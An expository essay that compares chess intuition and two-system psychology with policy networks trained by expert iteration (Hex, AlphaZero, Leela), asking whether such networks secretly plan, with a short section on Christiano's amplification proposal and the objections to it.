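# Chess expertise and fast-and-slow thinking as models of networks trained on search

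## Background: how people and programs choose a move

A strong chess player who looks at an unfamiliar position often thinks of a good move within seconds, before working anything out. A neural network trained on chess can also produce a good move almost at once. Psychologists have explained the human skill as recognition: years of study leave a player with a large store of familiar patterns, which bring moves to mind. Computer scientists have described the network in similar terms. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced expert iteration, which trains a network on the results of slow search, and they likened the network to human intuition and the search to human deliberation. How far does knowing how chess players judge a position quickly help us understand what a chess network computes?

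The answer matters because someone who hears that a network is "only intuition" will probably infer that it does not plan. Anthony and colleagues wrote that the networks in standard reinforcement learning choose actions "with no lookahead; this is analogous to System 1". An essay on AI safety, *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, argues that systems which rely on stored judgment are likely to be safer than systems which search, and that a network with a fixed number of computing steps leaves little room for a powerful search inside it. The essay hedges the second claim heavily, and several readers disputed it in the comments, one of them arguing that nobody knows what structure such a search would need. Chess is a good place to test the inference that these networks do not plan, since researchers know what planning in chess looks like and can check for it.

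### The game tree

Nothing in chess is hidden from either player, so in principle a player could find the best move by trying every possible continuation. These continuations form the game tree, in which each position is a point and each legal move is a line to the position that results. The tree starts at the current position, and every branch ends in a win, a loss or a draw. A ply is one move by one side, so a White move and the Black reply make two plies. Chess players usually count that pair as a single move, while some papers on networks use "move" to mean a ply.

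The number of possible lines of play multiplies with each ply. Plaat (2020), in the textbook *Learning to Play*, puts the number of legal moves in a typical chess position at around 35. This gives 35³, or about 43,000, lines of three plies and nearly 3 × 10¹⁵ lines of ten. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) made the classic estimate of 10¹²⁰ lines for a whole game, allowing about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of plies and 40 pairs per game. The 1,000 is 30 × 30 rounded up, and the 30 matches an estimate by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, according to The Spectator's *It's a knockout*. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, estimates that modern hardware is about 10⁸ times faster, which makes no practical difference. There are far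 fewer positions than lines because many lines lead to the same position, but Plaat's figure of 10⁴⁷ positions is still too many to store in a table with an entry for each.

Tree search therefore explores only part of the tree. The program tries out moves and replies to some depth, then scores the positions where it stops by a rule of thumb, such as a count of the pieces on each side. It carries these scores back to the present position by a procedure called minimax. This takes the highest score among the available moves on the program's turns and the lowest on the opponent's, because it assumes the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program.

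Shannon distinguished a "Type A" program, which examines every move to a fixed depth, from a "Type B" program, which follows only the promising lines. A Type B program needs a way to tell which lines are promising before it searches them, which neural networks later provided. Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search used in expert iteration, is also selective. It runs more trials on moves that have done well so far, and will miss some moves altogether.

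### Policy networks, value networks and ratings

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets gradually. A policy network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move. A value network takes a position and estimates how likely it is to be won. Often the two are separate outputs of a single network. A forward pass is one run from input to output, with no outside search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a policy network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each forward pass takes the position through those 15 layers once, in order, so an easy position gets exactly as many steps as a very hard one. A human player, by contrast, can spend longer on a hard position.

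Inside a full chess program, the networks guide a search. The policy network narrows the search, as Anthony and colleagues put it, and the value network reduces the depth it needs, because the program can stop early and rely on the estimate. A program can also use either network without the full search. With a policy network, it plays the most probable move. With a value network, it evaluates every position one ply away and picks the one that is worst for the opponent. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used that second rule for some of their networks and counted the result as play without explicit search. Play "without search" can therefore still involve some thirty forward passes and looking one ply ahead, so it helps to check which kind of network an author means.

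Elo ratings measure playing strength. Only the difference between two ratings carries information; FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, describes its own scale as arbitrary. An approximate formula in FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* turns a rating lead of D points into an expected share of the points, with a draw as half a point:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. A rating also depends on the opponents. Ruoss and colleagues had one network play on the chess site Lichess, where its rating was 2299 against other programs and 2895 against people. The 596-point gap can't be read as a difference in strength, which would give an expected score of 0.97, because both ratings belong to the same network.

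### One position, two ways to find the move

Chess players letter the columns a to h from White's left and number the rows 1 to 8 from White's side. In this example, White has a king on g1, a queen on c4, a knight on h6 and pawns on g2 and h2. Black has a king on h8, a queen on d8, a rook on f8 and pawns on g7 and h7. It is White's turn. Black is slightly ahead, with a rook against a knight, and can capture that knight next turn with the pawn on g7.

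White wins by moving the queen to g8, beside the Black king, where the rook has to take it. The rook now occupies the king's last free square, and the knight gives checkmate from f7.

An experienced player may see this without effort. Players call the finish Philidor's legacy. A Spanish book described it in 1497, and many people learn it as beginners. A cornered king behind its own pawns, a rook close by, a knight on h6 and a queen with a clear diagonal to g8 together suggest the sacrifice. A player who knows the pattern can name the queen move before thinking about Black's reply, and need not consider any other move.

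Someone who has never met the pattern can still find the move by calculation. White has 34 legal moves. One tempting candidate is knight to f7 immediately, which gives check and attacks the Black queen. But the rook takes the knight, the White queen takes the rook, and each side is left with a queen and two pawns, roughly level. Queen to g8 is better, but seeing why takes three plies. The knight guards g8, so the king cannot capture the queen, and the rook's capture is the only legal reply. After these two plies White has lost a queen for nothing, and a search that stopped there and counted pieces would reject the move. One ply deeper, the knight moves to f7 and gives checkmate, because Black pieces occupy all three squares next to the king and nothing can take the knight. These three plies are the principal variation, the line of best moves for both sides.

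Both players write down the same move, so the move alone doesn't show how either of them found it. Similarly, a policy network that gives most of its probability to the queen move may be responding only to the arrangement of pieces, or its calculation may somehow involve the knight's later jump to f7. Jenner and colleagues used similar positions in their experiments, including one in which White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h4. They looked inside the network for traces of the later moves because the output could not distinguish between these two possibilities.

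### System 1, System 2 and amortized search

The terms System 1 and System 2 come from psychology. In *Of 2 Minds*, the first chapter of his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman defines System 1 as thinking that runs automatically and quickly, with little or no effort. System 2 is effortful thinking, which needs attention and suffers when a person is distracted. Answering 2 + 2 uses System 1, while working out that 17 × 24 is 408 uses System 2, because it takes a series of steps and requires keeping intermediate results in mind. Kahneman's list of System 1 activities includes finding a strong move in chess, if the person is a chess master.

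He also warns against taking the two systems too literally. "System 2 multiplies" is shorthand for saying that mental arithmetic is voluntary, tiring and hard to do while driving; it does not explain how anyone multiplies. Likewise, calling a network "System 1" at best describes how its answer arrives, and explains little about the calculation behind it. Psychologists also disagree about how well the two-system scheme fits expert intuition in people.

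Arithmetic also shows how slow thinking can turn into fast thinking. A child first works out 6 × 7 by adding sevens, and after enough repetition recalls 42 without calculating. Plaat uses this same multiplication to explain networks that learn from search. The slow process supplies worked examples, and the fast process learns from them. Amortized search spreads the computation over many uses. It does the searching in advance and stores the results in a fast judgment, so that each later use needs little computation.

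Preparing the training data can take a great deal of computing. Ruoss and colleagues ran Stockfish, a leading search-based chess engine, for up to 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion possible moves, a total of about 8,864 days if done one after another. They then trained networks to predict Stockfish's evaluations. A trained network estimates the evaluation of a new move in a single forward pass.

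Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, found something similar in people on a much smaller scale. They showed 146 participants a chain of command of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe, and asked whether particular officers would defect. One of the harder questions contained an easier one as a part. Participants' answers to these two questions had a correlation of 0.28 when the easier one came first, but the correlation disappeared when the order was reversed. In a second experiment, participants were also faster when the easier question came first. The correlation is modest, and reusing a thought from a minute ago is very different from drawing on ten years of chess study, but the result is direct evidence that people reuse earlier reasoning when a related problem comes up.

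The comparison with a multiplication table is misleading in one respect, because a table holds only the products someone has entered, and 17 × 24 is not among them. A chess network has to deal with positions it never met in training. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions on which Ruoss and colleagues tested their networks had appeared in the training data. The network must therefore have learned some general way of estimating, and estimates can be wrong. *Hybrid predictive coding*, a paper on perception, uses the term "amortisation gap" for the accuracy lost when one shared set of parameters serves every case instead of a fresh calculation for each. The word "amortized" does not specify how the network makes its estimates. A network that learned from the results of search may have learned many rules of thumb, or it may have learned to do some of the searching itself.

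### Fast, unconscious, and without look-ahead

The word "intuition" suggests that a judgment is fast, unconscious and made without look-ahead. These are separate properties, and inferring one from another causes a good deal of confusion.

Speed depends as much on who or what carries out a method as on the method itself. Stockfish uses tree search, and at 50 milliseconds a move it is faster than any human glance. Alan Turing designed a chess program around 1950 that also used search. No computer of the time could run it, so he carried out the instructions by hand, taking about half an hour a move according to Plaat. Working through one forward pass of a modern chess network with pencil and paper would take longer than a career, although the computation would be the same.

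Awareness is also a poor guide to whether a person or program is looking ahead. Psychologists call a judgment unconscious when the person cannot tell how it came about. Kahneman opens his chapter with a photograph of an angry woman, and points out that the viewer senses, with no effort or intention, that she is about to say something unkind in a loud voice. This System 1 judgment is about the future. Few people suppose that an ordinary chess engine is conscious of anything, yet it looks ahead all the time.

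Look-ahead is any use of possible future moves in choosing the present one, and it comes in degrees. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a study of a network that solves box-pushing puzzles, distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which produces several complete or partial plans, evaluates where each would lead and selects the best. In the example position, a network is looking ahead if it represents the knight's arrival on f7 and favours the queen sacrifice because of it, even if it compares that line with nothing else. It is searching if it also works out the immediate knight check and compares the two lines. A network that responds only to the present arrangement of the pieces does neither, but it could still return the same move in the same time. Jenner and colleagues report evidence that Leela's policy network represents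 future moves in some positions, and that its choice there depends on them, all within one forward pass.

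## Expert iteration: training a network on the results of search

Leela's policy network learned its judgments from tree search. Two groups independently developed the training method in 2017. DeepMind used it to build AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. Anthony and colleagues applied it to Hex, a simpler game, and named it expert iteration. They compared it to a feedback loop in human thinking, in which a player's intuition quickly picks out the lines worth analysing, repeated deep study gradually improves that intuition, and better intuition leads to better analysis. They ran no experiments on people, but they showed that a program can learn this way.

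In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells. One tries to connect the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and the other tries to connect the left and right edges. Games cannot end in a draw, and a computer can play one out very quickly. All the 2017 experiments used a 9 × 9 board.

### The training loop

The expert is a slow tree search and the apprentice is a fast policy network. Each round of expert iteration has four steps:

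1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program keeps positions from those games. Anthony and colleagues kept only one position per game, because positions from the same game are too alike to add much.
2. The expert searches each of these positions, and the program stores the result as a target.
3. The program trains an apprentice to reproduce the targets from the positions alone.
4. The new apprentice goes into the search as a guide. This makes the expert stronger, and the next round begins.

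An unguided search needs only the rules of the game, so the loop can start without a strong player to copy. In ordinary imitation learning, a network copies a fixed expert and tends to stop improving at about the expert's level. In expert iteration, the expert improves every round, so the network can keep improving too. How fast this happens depends on how far the expert outplays the apprentice and how closely the new apprentice can imitate the expert.

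Most of the running time goes into step 2, because a search takes orders of magnitude longer than the network's calculations in training. The apprentice's target is a list of numbers, one for each possible move, which takes up well under a kilobyte. The list shows which moves came out well, but not why, because it leaves out the lines the search tried and the replies that refuted them.

### Inside the search

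Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree one trial at a time. *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. A trial starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet there. The program adds that position and evaluates it. It then carries the result back up the path, updating the number of trials that have gone through each move and their average result. After the last trial, the program plays the move with the most trials.

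In the unguided Hex version, the program evaluates a new position by finishing the game with random moves and noting who won. One random game is poor evidence, but each search runs 10,000 trials.

On the way down, the program needs a rule for choosing which move to try next. The standard one gives each move *a* in position *s* a score and takes the highest:

UCT(s,a) = r(s,a)/n(s,a) + c·√(log n(s) / n(s,a))

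Here n(s) is the number of trials that have passed through the position, n(s,a) is the number that then tried the move, and r(s,a) is the total of their results, counting 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The first part is the move's average result. The second is larger for moves with few trials, so the search does not abandon a move after one unlucky game. Suppose a position has had 100 trials and c is 0.25, the value Anthony and colleagues used for unguided search. One move has won 33 of its 60 trials and another has won 5 of 10. Their scores are about 0.55 + 0.07 = 0.62 and 0.50 + 0.17 = 0.67, so the search picks the second move over the first, although the second has won a smaller share of its trials.

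To let the apprentice guide the search, Anthony and colleagues added a bonus to this score:

w·π(a|s) / (n(s,a) + 1)

π(a|s) is the policy network's probability for the move, and w sets how much weight the network gets. They found by tuning that w = 100 worked well. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.6, the bonus is 60 when the move has had no trials. It falls to 30 after one trial, 6 after nine and 0.6 after 99. An average result can never exceed 1, so at first the network settles almost everything. By the hundredth trial its bonus is about the size of a typical average result, and after several thousand it hardly counts. A weight of 100 is also close to the average number of trials per move at the start of the search, since 10,000 trials over 81 cells is about 123 each.

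The guidance was stronger than this example suggests, because the π in the formula is a sharpened version of the network's output. At the setting Anthony and colleagues chose, sharpening turns a twofold difference in probability between two moves into about a thousandfold difference. The search still tries every legal move in the current position at least once, even those the network rates very low, because the second part of the UCT score is infinite for a move with no trials.

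### What the apprentice copies

The obvious target is the move that the search chose. Anthony and colleagues used the whole distribution of trials instead. If 8,000 of 10,000 trials went through a move, its target is 0.80. They then trained the network to reduce this loss:

L = −Σₐ [n(s,a)/n(s)] · log π(a|s)

This quantity is the cross-entropy between the search's shares and the network's probabilities. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

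Take a position with three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it would play the first. The search spends 15 per cent of its trials on the first move, 80 per cent on the second and 5 per cent on the third. The loss is

0.15 × 0.511 + 0.80 × 1.204 + 0.05 × 2.303 = 1.155 nats

where 0.511, 1.204 and 2.303 are the negative logarithms of the network's three probabilities. The lowest possible loss for this target is 0.613 nats, which the network would reach by returning exactly 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. It can't reach zero, because the target is itself spread over several moves. Training shifts the parameters to close the difference of 0.542, mostly by moving probability from the first move to the second. Next time, the network's first choice in this position may well be the move that previously took a search to find.

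Using shares as the target helps in close decisions. Suppose the search divides its trials 51 to 49 between two moves and the network predicts 49 to 51. If the target were only the chosen move, the network's loss would be 0.713 nats above the minimum of zero, as if it had made a serious mistake. With shares, its loss is less than 0.001 nats above the minimum. The network can then use its limited capacity for positions where the choice matters. Shares also give the network information about the moves that the search did not choose, which is useful when the network guides later searches.

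Anthony and colleagues tested the two kinds of target on the same 100,000 positions. The resulting networks predicted the search's choice almost equally well, with error rates of 47.0 per cent for chosen-move targets and 47.7 per cent for shares. But the network trained on shares was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, evidently because its mistakes were less serious.

### The Hex results

The apprentice first had to learn from the unguided search. Its first 100,000 positions came from games that a weaker search, with 1,000 trials per move, played against itself. Anthony and colleagues then added three more batches of 100,000 positions from the apprentice's own games, including positions it reached through its own mistakes. The extra data made the apprentice 120 Elo points stronger.

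The finished network won 87 of 162 games of Hex, or 54 per cent, against the search it had imitated. Chance alone could shift that figure by about eight percentage points either way, so the two were roughly equal. In an earlier attempt by other researchers, on Atari video games, the network remained much weaker than its search even with 800,000 examples. Although the finished Hex network matched the search in playing strength, the early networks had disagreed with it about the best move in nearly half of all positions. Many of these disagreements may have been harmless, since a Hex position can have more than one winning move, but they make it hard to think of the network as a compressed copy of the search.

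Putting the network inside the search made a much larger difference. Guided search won 97 per cent of its games against unguided search with the same number of trials. The network made each trial take about twice as long, so a fair comparison would give unguided search twice as many. Doubling the trials helps only a little, because unguided search with twice the trials won just 56 per cent of its games against the same search without them. By the rating formula, 97 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 600 points and 56 per cent to about 40.

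The full loop also beat REINFORCE, the usual alternative at the time, in which the network plays whole games without search and training makes the moves from won games more likely. Both methods started from the same network. Over five training runs each, expert iteration reached stronger play sooner and varied little between runs. Anthony and colleagues attribute this to the search, which checks several replies to every move and so stops the network from learning tricks that work only against its current opponent. Adding new positions in small, frequent batches worked better than adding them in three large rounds of 243,000.

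The researchers added a value network to the final program after the dataset had reached about 550,000 positions, and then collected another 7.4 million. Searching all these positions would take roughly four weeks on one machine at 0.3 seconds each, the time the finished program needed for a search. The value network learned from the results of games between apprentices, because playing enough expert games would have taken far too much computation.

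Anthony and colleagues tested their program against MoHex 1.0, whose family of programs had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. MoHex used specialised methods to prove that certain moves could be ignored, while the new program had started from the rules alone. The new program won 75.3 per cent of games when each had 10,000 trials, and 59.3 per cent when MoHex had 100,000. These results were impressive in 2017, but they did not establish it as the best Hex program. A newer MoHex, which the team could not obtain, was about 250 Elo points stronger than version 1.0 on a larger board, while a 75.3 per cent win rate corresponds to a lead of only 194 points.

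Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used the same kind of loop to train networks that reached perfect play on the same 9 × 9 board in a little under three hours on a single graphics card.

### When stored search pays off

Whether training was worth the expense depends on how often someone uses the network. Let a search cost S and a forward pass cost c, and suppose that N positions were searched to train the network. Choosing U moves by search costs US. Choosing them with the network costs NS for the training data plus Uc. The two are equal when

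U = NS / (S − c)

If a forward pass takes a thousandth of the computation of a search, the network trained on 400,000 Hex positions has to choose about 400,400 moves to save as much computation as the searches for its training data used. One player makes at most 41 moves in a game on this board, so that is nearly 10,000 full-length games. The break-even number is always close to N when a forward pass takes far less computation than a search. For the chess networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations, it would be about 15.3 billion evaluated moves. The formula leaves out the computation needed to adjust the parameters and to play the games that supplied the positions, both of which raise the number.

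During expert iteration, the network makes each search better for roughly the same effort, as in the 97 per cent result. A guided search calls the network many times, but a call does not save S, the effort of a full search, because the program would not have run a full search at each of those points anyway.

Jones measured the trade-off between computing in training and computing during play directly in 9 × 9 Hex. Ten times as much computing in training could replace about fifteen times as much during play, with no loss of strength. A program that needed a tree of 150 positions for each move would then need only about 10. Jones had expected search during play to need much less additional computing than training for the same improvement, since search deals with only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. But these figures are ratios, and whether the extra training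 is worthwhile still depends on the number of moves played, because the large increase in training happens once, while each move saves only a little computing.

All of this assumes that the network plays as well as the search. When it doesn't, part of the shortfall is the amortization gap, the loss that comes from using the same parameters for every case. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured this gap in networks that learn to describe images with a small set of hidden variables. They compared the network's description of each image with the best description of the same form, which they found by optimizing for that image alone. They separately measured the approximation gap, which arises when even the best description of that form is inadequate.

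A policy network can output any set of probabilities over the legal moves, so the form of its output adds nothing to its loss. In the three-move example, fitting that position alone would bring the loss down to 0.613 nats. If the loss on that position stayed at 0.70 after long training on millions of positions, the remaining 0.087 would be an amortization gap, which training could not close without making the network worse at other positions.

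In Cremer and colleagues' image networks, the gap made up 48 per cent of the total error on handwritten digits, 58 per cent on pictures of clothing and 72 per cent on small colour photographs. Adding capacity to the part of the network that produces the descriptions reduced the gap on the first two. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) proves that, in another kind of network, a better way of pooling the inputs makes the gap shrink much faster as data accumulate. The percentages don't carry over to chess, but the results suggest that a larger or better designed policy network should need less help from search.

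In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to policy networks that control simulated bodies. The gap had only a minor effect on performance, and did more harm by keeping the network from trying good actions during training. They narrowed it by letting the network revise its answer several times, with feedback on each attempt. They also point out that an ordinary policy network has to be retrained for a new objective. To play a chess variant in which checkmate loses, someone using search would only have to change how it scores the end of the game, whereas a policy network would keep proposing moves that give checkmate until it was retrained.

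A network that averages 54 per cent against its search may still make serious errors in a minority of positions and offset them with better play in others. In chess, these errors are likely in positions like the earlier queen sacrifice, where one unusual move wins but everything else about the position suggests a different move. Searching during play can correct the error, but only in the position being searched, because it doesn't change the network's parameters.

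### AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and Leela

AlphaGo Zero used the same loop, and Anthony and colleagues estimate that its training took about 100,000 times as much computing. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe how a network that started with no knowledge of Go played against itself with the help of a search, learned to predict the search's moves and the winner, and was then used in the search again. After three days, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its search used the network to evaluate each new position instead of random playouts.

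Its search formula also used the network differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the bonus as c·π(a|s)·√n(s)/(n(s,a)+1), in the notation used above. The fixed weight of 100 has become c·√n(s), which grows during the search. With c = 1, it would be 10 after 100 trials and 40 after 1,600, the number AlphaGo Zero ran for each move. As a result, a move's score rises while the search is trying other moves. The program also added random noise to the network's probabilities at the current position, so that any move might be tried.

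*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to chess with a program called AlphaZero. Its network has a policy output and a value output, and the training loss is the sum of an error for each. The policy error is the cross-entropy with the search's shares, as in Hex. The value error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual result of the game, counted as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The team used 5,000 processors to generate games by search and 64 newer ones to train the network on those games.

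In a 100-game match at one minute per move, AlphaZero beat the Stockfish of that time with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues call this more selective search arguably more "human-like" and trace it to Shannon's 1950 proposal. No person could consider anywhere near 80,000 positions a second, so the resemblance is in how the program allocates its search.

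Leela Chess Zero followed AlphaZero's example. According to the project's *lc0 training* (2018), the first network has random parameters and plays mostly random moves. But even random games end in a win, a loss or a draw, so the network can learn from the results. The developers then adjust the network according to how well it predicted the best moves and the winner.

Researchers have since applied the loop beyond board games. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies it to language models. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) uses it to plan how a robot rearranges objects, and trains the value network on the fraction of the search's branches that ended in success. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) uses a best-of-100 search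 as the expert instead of a tree search, and runs it on 1,000 new problems in each round.

### The same loop in an alignment proposal

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, saw AlphaGo Zero as a model for training AI systems to do what people want. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he proposed keeping its training loop but replacing the tree search. A fast system would answer questions, and a slower process would use it many times, for instance by splitting a hard question into easier ones and combining the answers. Training would then teach the fast system to give the slower process's answer immediately, and the cycle would repeat.

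This loop appealed to Christiano because it needs no reward to maximise. He thought it unclear where to find a reward that faithfully tracks what people care about, and saw this as a key source of danger. If the slow process made a system more capable without changing its aims, repeating it should produce a system that was both powerful and safe. He thought tree search would not preserve a system's aims outside games, since it optimises for whatever goal someone has written down, but that letting a well-meaning system "think longer" might.

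One reader pointed out that the training step could introduce unwanted behaviour, and considered this the hardest part of the scheme. Another observed that a game of Go always ends with a winner, so the network's predictions can be checked against real results, while a system that answers questions has no such check. In a reply published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky also objected to the slow process, arguing that a system built from well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole, because no single part may understand what the whole is doing.

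Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the loop without an outside score by training networks on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph of 64. A simple program, rather than a person, split up the questions. The networks learned almost as quickly as others trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computing per question. The experiments showed that the loop can be stable without an outside score on problems that a program can divide neatly, but left open whether people could divide up the questions that matter.

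Christiano and colleagues also expect that the trained network will generally not follow the steps of the process that taught it, and this point applies to chess too. Questions are divided into smaller ones only to make the training data, and the network can reach the same answers in other ways, including by rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole.

### The comparison as four claims

The analogy between intuition and a policy network combines four claims, and expert iteration supports them to different degrees.

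1. *Fast judgment stores the results of earlier slow analysis.* For the network this is true by design, since its targets are the search's shares. What it receives is a verdict on each position, without the lines that led to it. The store can also come to exceed any single analysis that went into it: in the Hex experiments, later apprentices comfortably outplayed the experts of earlier rounds. For human players the claim is a hypothesis about where intuition comes from, and the Hex experiments have no bearing on it.

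2. *Fast judgment steers slow analysis.* The search bonus does exactly this, and the 97 per cent result shows how much it can help. The formula also fixes how quickly the influence fades as evidence accumulates. Nobody has to assume that a person's first impression fades at a similar rate, or at all.

3. *Slow analysis corrects fast judgment through training.* A search can overrule the network during a game, but this changes only the move. The network will return the same probabilities the next time the position comes up, unless someone trains it on the result in between. Correction also depends on the search giving the right move enough trials to discover its merits. A network that is confidently wrong can steer the search away from the evidence against it, which is why both programs made sure that unlikely moves would get some trials.

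4. *Fast judgment does no look-ahead itself.* Anthony and colleagues took this for granted when they likened networks without search to System 1, and nothing in their method requires it. The loss compares the network's probabilities with the search's shares and is indifferent to how the network arrived at them. Nor is a search inside a network impossible. Guez and colleagues built one deliberately: their network runs trials, evaluates positions and passes the results back up a tree, with learned calculations in place of the usual formulas. It outperformed ordinary Monte Carlo tree search in small searches on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. But its designers had supplied the tree and the rules of the puzzle. An ordinary policy network has neither, so any look-ahead inside it would have to develop during training, because it helped to predict what the search would choose.

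## Whether two-system theory describes expert intuition

The claim that fast judgment does no look-ahead comes from treating a policy network as an example of System 1. Whether that is justified depends on how psychologists define System 1, and the leading theorists have narrowed the definition considerably over the years.

### What defines the two kinds of thinking

Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, describes the two systems much as he does in his later book, but also calls System 1 associative and often emotional, and System 2 serial. He considers effort the most useful sign of which system a mental process belongs to, because psychologists can test for it. Effortful tasks interfere with each other, so an experimenter can ask people to hold several digits in mind and see whether they do worse on another task. If they don't, that task probably needs little of System 2. This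 test has no obvious equivalent for a policy network, since a forward pass does the same calculation whatever else the computer is doing.

Other psychologists added many more features. In *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, Evans (2008) collected 22 contrasting pairs from the literature, such as unconscious and conscious, parallel and sequential, and old and recent in evolution. He doubted that they all belonged together. System 1 seemed to cover several different things, including vision, conditioning and automatic habits. The accounts agreed most firmly that System 2 uses working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. This explains why System 2 is slow, proceeds one step at a time and can't handle much at once. Evans wrote that sceptics might conclude there is only "one conscious working memory system and everything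 else", in which case calling a process System 1 conveys very little about it.

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, kept just two defining features for each kind of thinking. System 1 processes are autonomous, meaning they run whenever something triggers them, and they do not need working memory. System 2 processes need working memory and involve mental simulation, in which a person imagines a situation while keeping it separate from what they believe to be real. Evans and Stanovich call the other features, including speed, "typical correlates", which often accompany one kind of thinking but are not required for it. They also returned to the older names "Type 1" and "Type 2" because "System 1" and "System 2" wrongly suggest two single mechanisms in the brain.

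### What expert iteration borrowed

Anthony and colleagues cite Kahneman's 2003 article and a 1984 paper by Evans. They describe System 1 as fast, unconscious and automatic, and System 2 as slow, conscious, explicit and rule-based. By 2017, Evans and Stanovich had already argued that speed, consciousness and the use of rules were correlates of the two systems rather than defining features. Anthony and colleagues also call System 2 unique to humans but use a tree search as its analogue, so they can't have meant the comparison to cover every feature.

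The most successful borrowing from two-system theory is the relation between the two systems. Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich all hold that System 1 supplies a default answer, which System 2 may override. In the Hex program, the move the network rates highest similarly starts with a large advantage, but the search can still choose another.

In people, however, the second step often doesn't happen. Kahneman gives the example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, most people first think of 10 cents. A moment's checking would show that the answer is 5 cents, but half of a group of 93 Princeton students got it wrong, as did 56 per cent of 293 students at Michigan. Evans and Stanovich add that people who feel sure of their first answer spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence has no relation to accuracy.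 People are therefore likely to leave an intuition uncorrected when it feels right. The Hex program, by contrast, runs all 10,000 trials on every position it uses for training, so a confident network can bias the search but can't prevent it.

Kahneman also describes a continuum from effortful to effortless thinking, with practice gradually moving a skill along it. The program instead has a sharp boundary between a single forward pass and a search that uses many passes.

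### Do the features go together?

The main objection to two-system theories is that the listed features do not reliably occur together. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued this in 2009, and Melnikoff and Bargh did so later. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer noted that six pairs of features allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but only two should ever occur if all six pairs must align.

Evans and Stanovich reply that no theorist they know of has required perfect alignment, and that a distinction between two kinds of thinking needs only one feature that reliably separates them. They also point to experiments on belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In one such argument, the premises are that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion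 is true but doesn't follow from the premises, and 71 per cent of participants accepted arguments of this type as valid. Only 10 per cent accepted equally invalid arguments whose conclusions were hard to believe.

When people solve reasoning problems under time pressure or while also doing a memory task, logic has less influence on their answers and the believability of the conclusion has more. If these burdens only made the problems harder, people should guess more, which would weaken both influences. The result is therefore good evidence that at least two processes contribute to the answers, although it comes from people solving unfamiliar puzzles, not experts using a practised skill.

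*Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich's article, argued that their final model resembles the single-process account they reject. The psychologist Wim De Neys has since revised the theory to allow that logically correct answers can also come from fast intuition. That helps to explain why fast answers are often right. But *Emotion Beyond Bias* points out that sensitivity to logic was supposed to be a mark of System 2, so the distinction between the systems now has less to explain. A commentary on De Neys, *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic but does not accurately describe behavior*, questions whether the revised theory can still be falsified and recommends testing which features each process has.

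### Why "fast" does not imply "no look-ahead"

A policy network's speed is not enough to show that it doesn't plan. By Evans and Stanovich's definition, only System 2 simulates possible futures, so a network that was purely System 1 would not do so. But they list the belief that fast processing must be Type 1 among the common fallacies about their theory, so a fast network is not necessarily System 1.

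Classifying the network as System 1 by their definition would require showing that it does no simulation, which is still in question. The network could also have a defining feature of each kind of processing. A forward pass is autonomous, since it runs whenever the program supplies a position, but it might still represent possible future moves. Psychologists designed the theory for people, and it has no obvious place for such a process.

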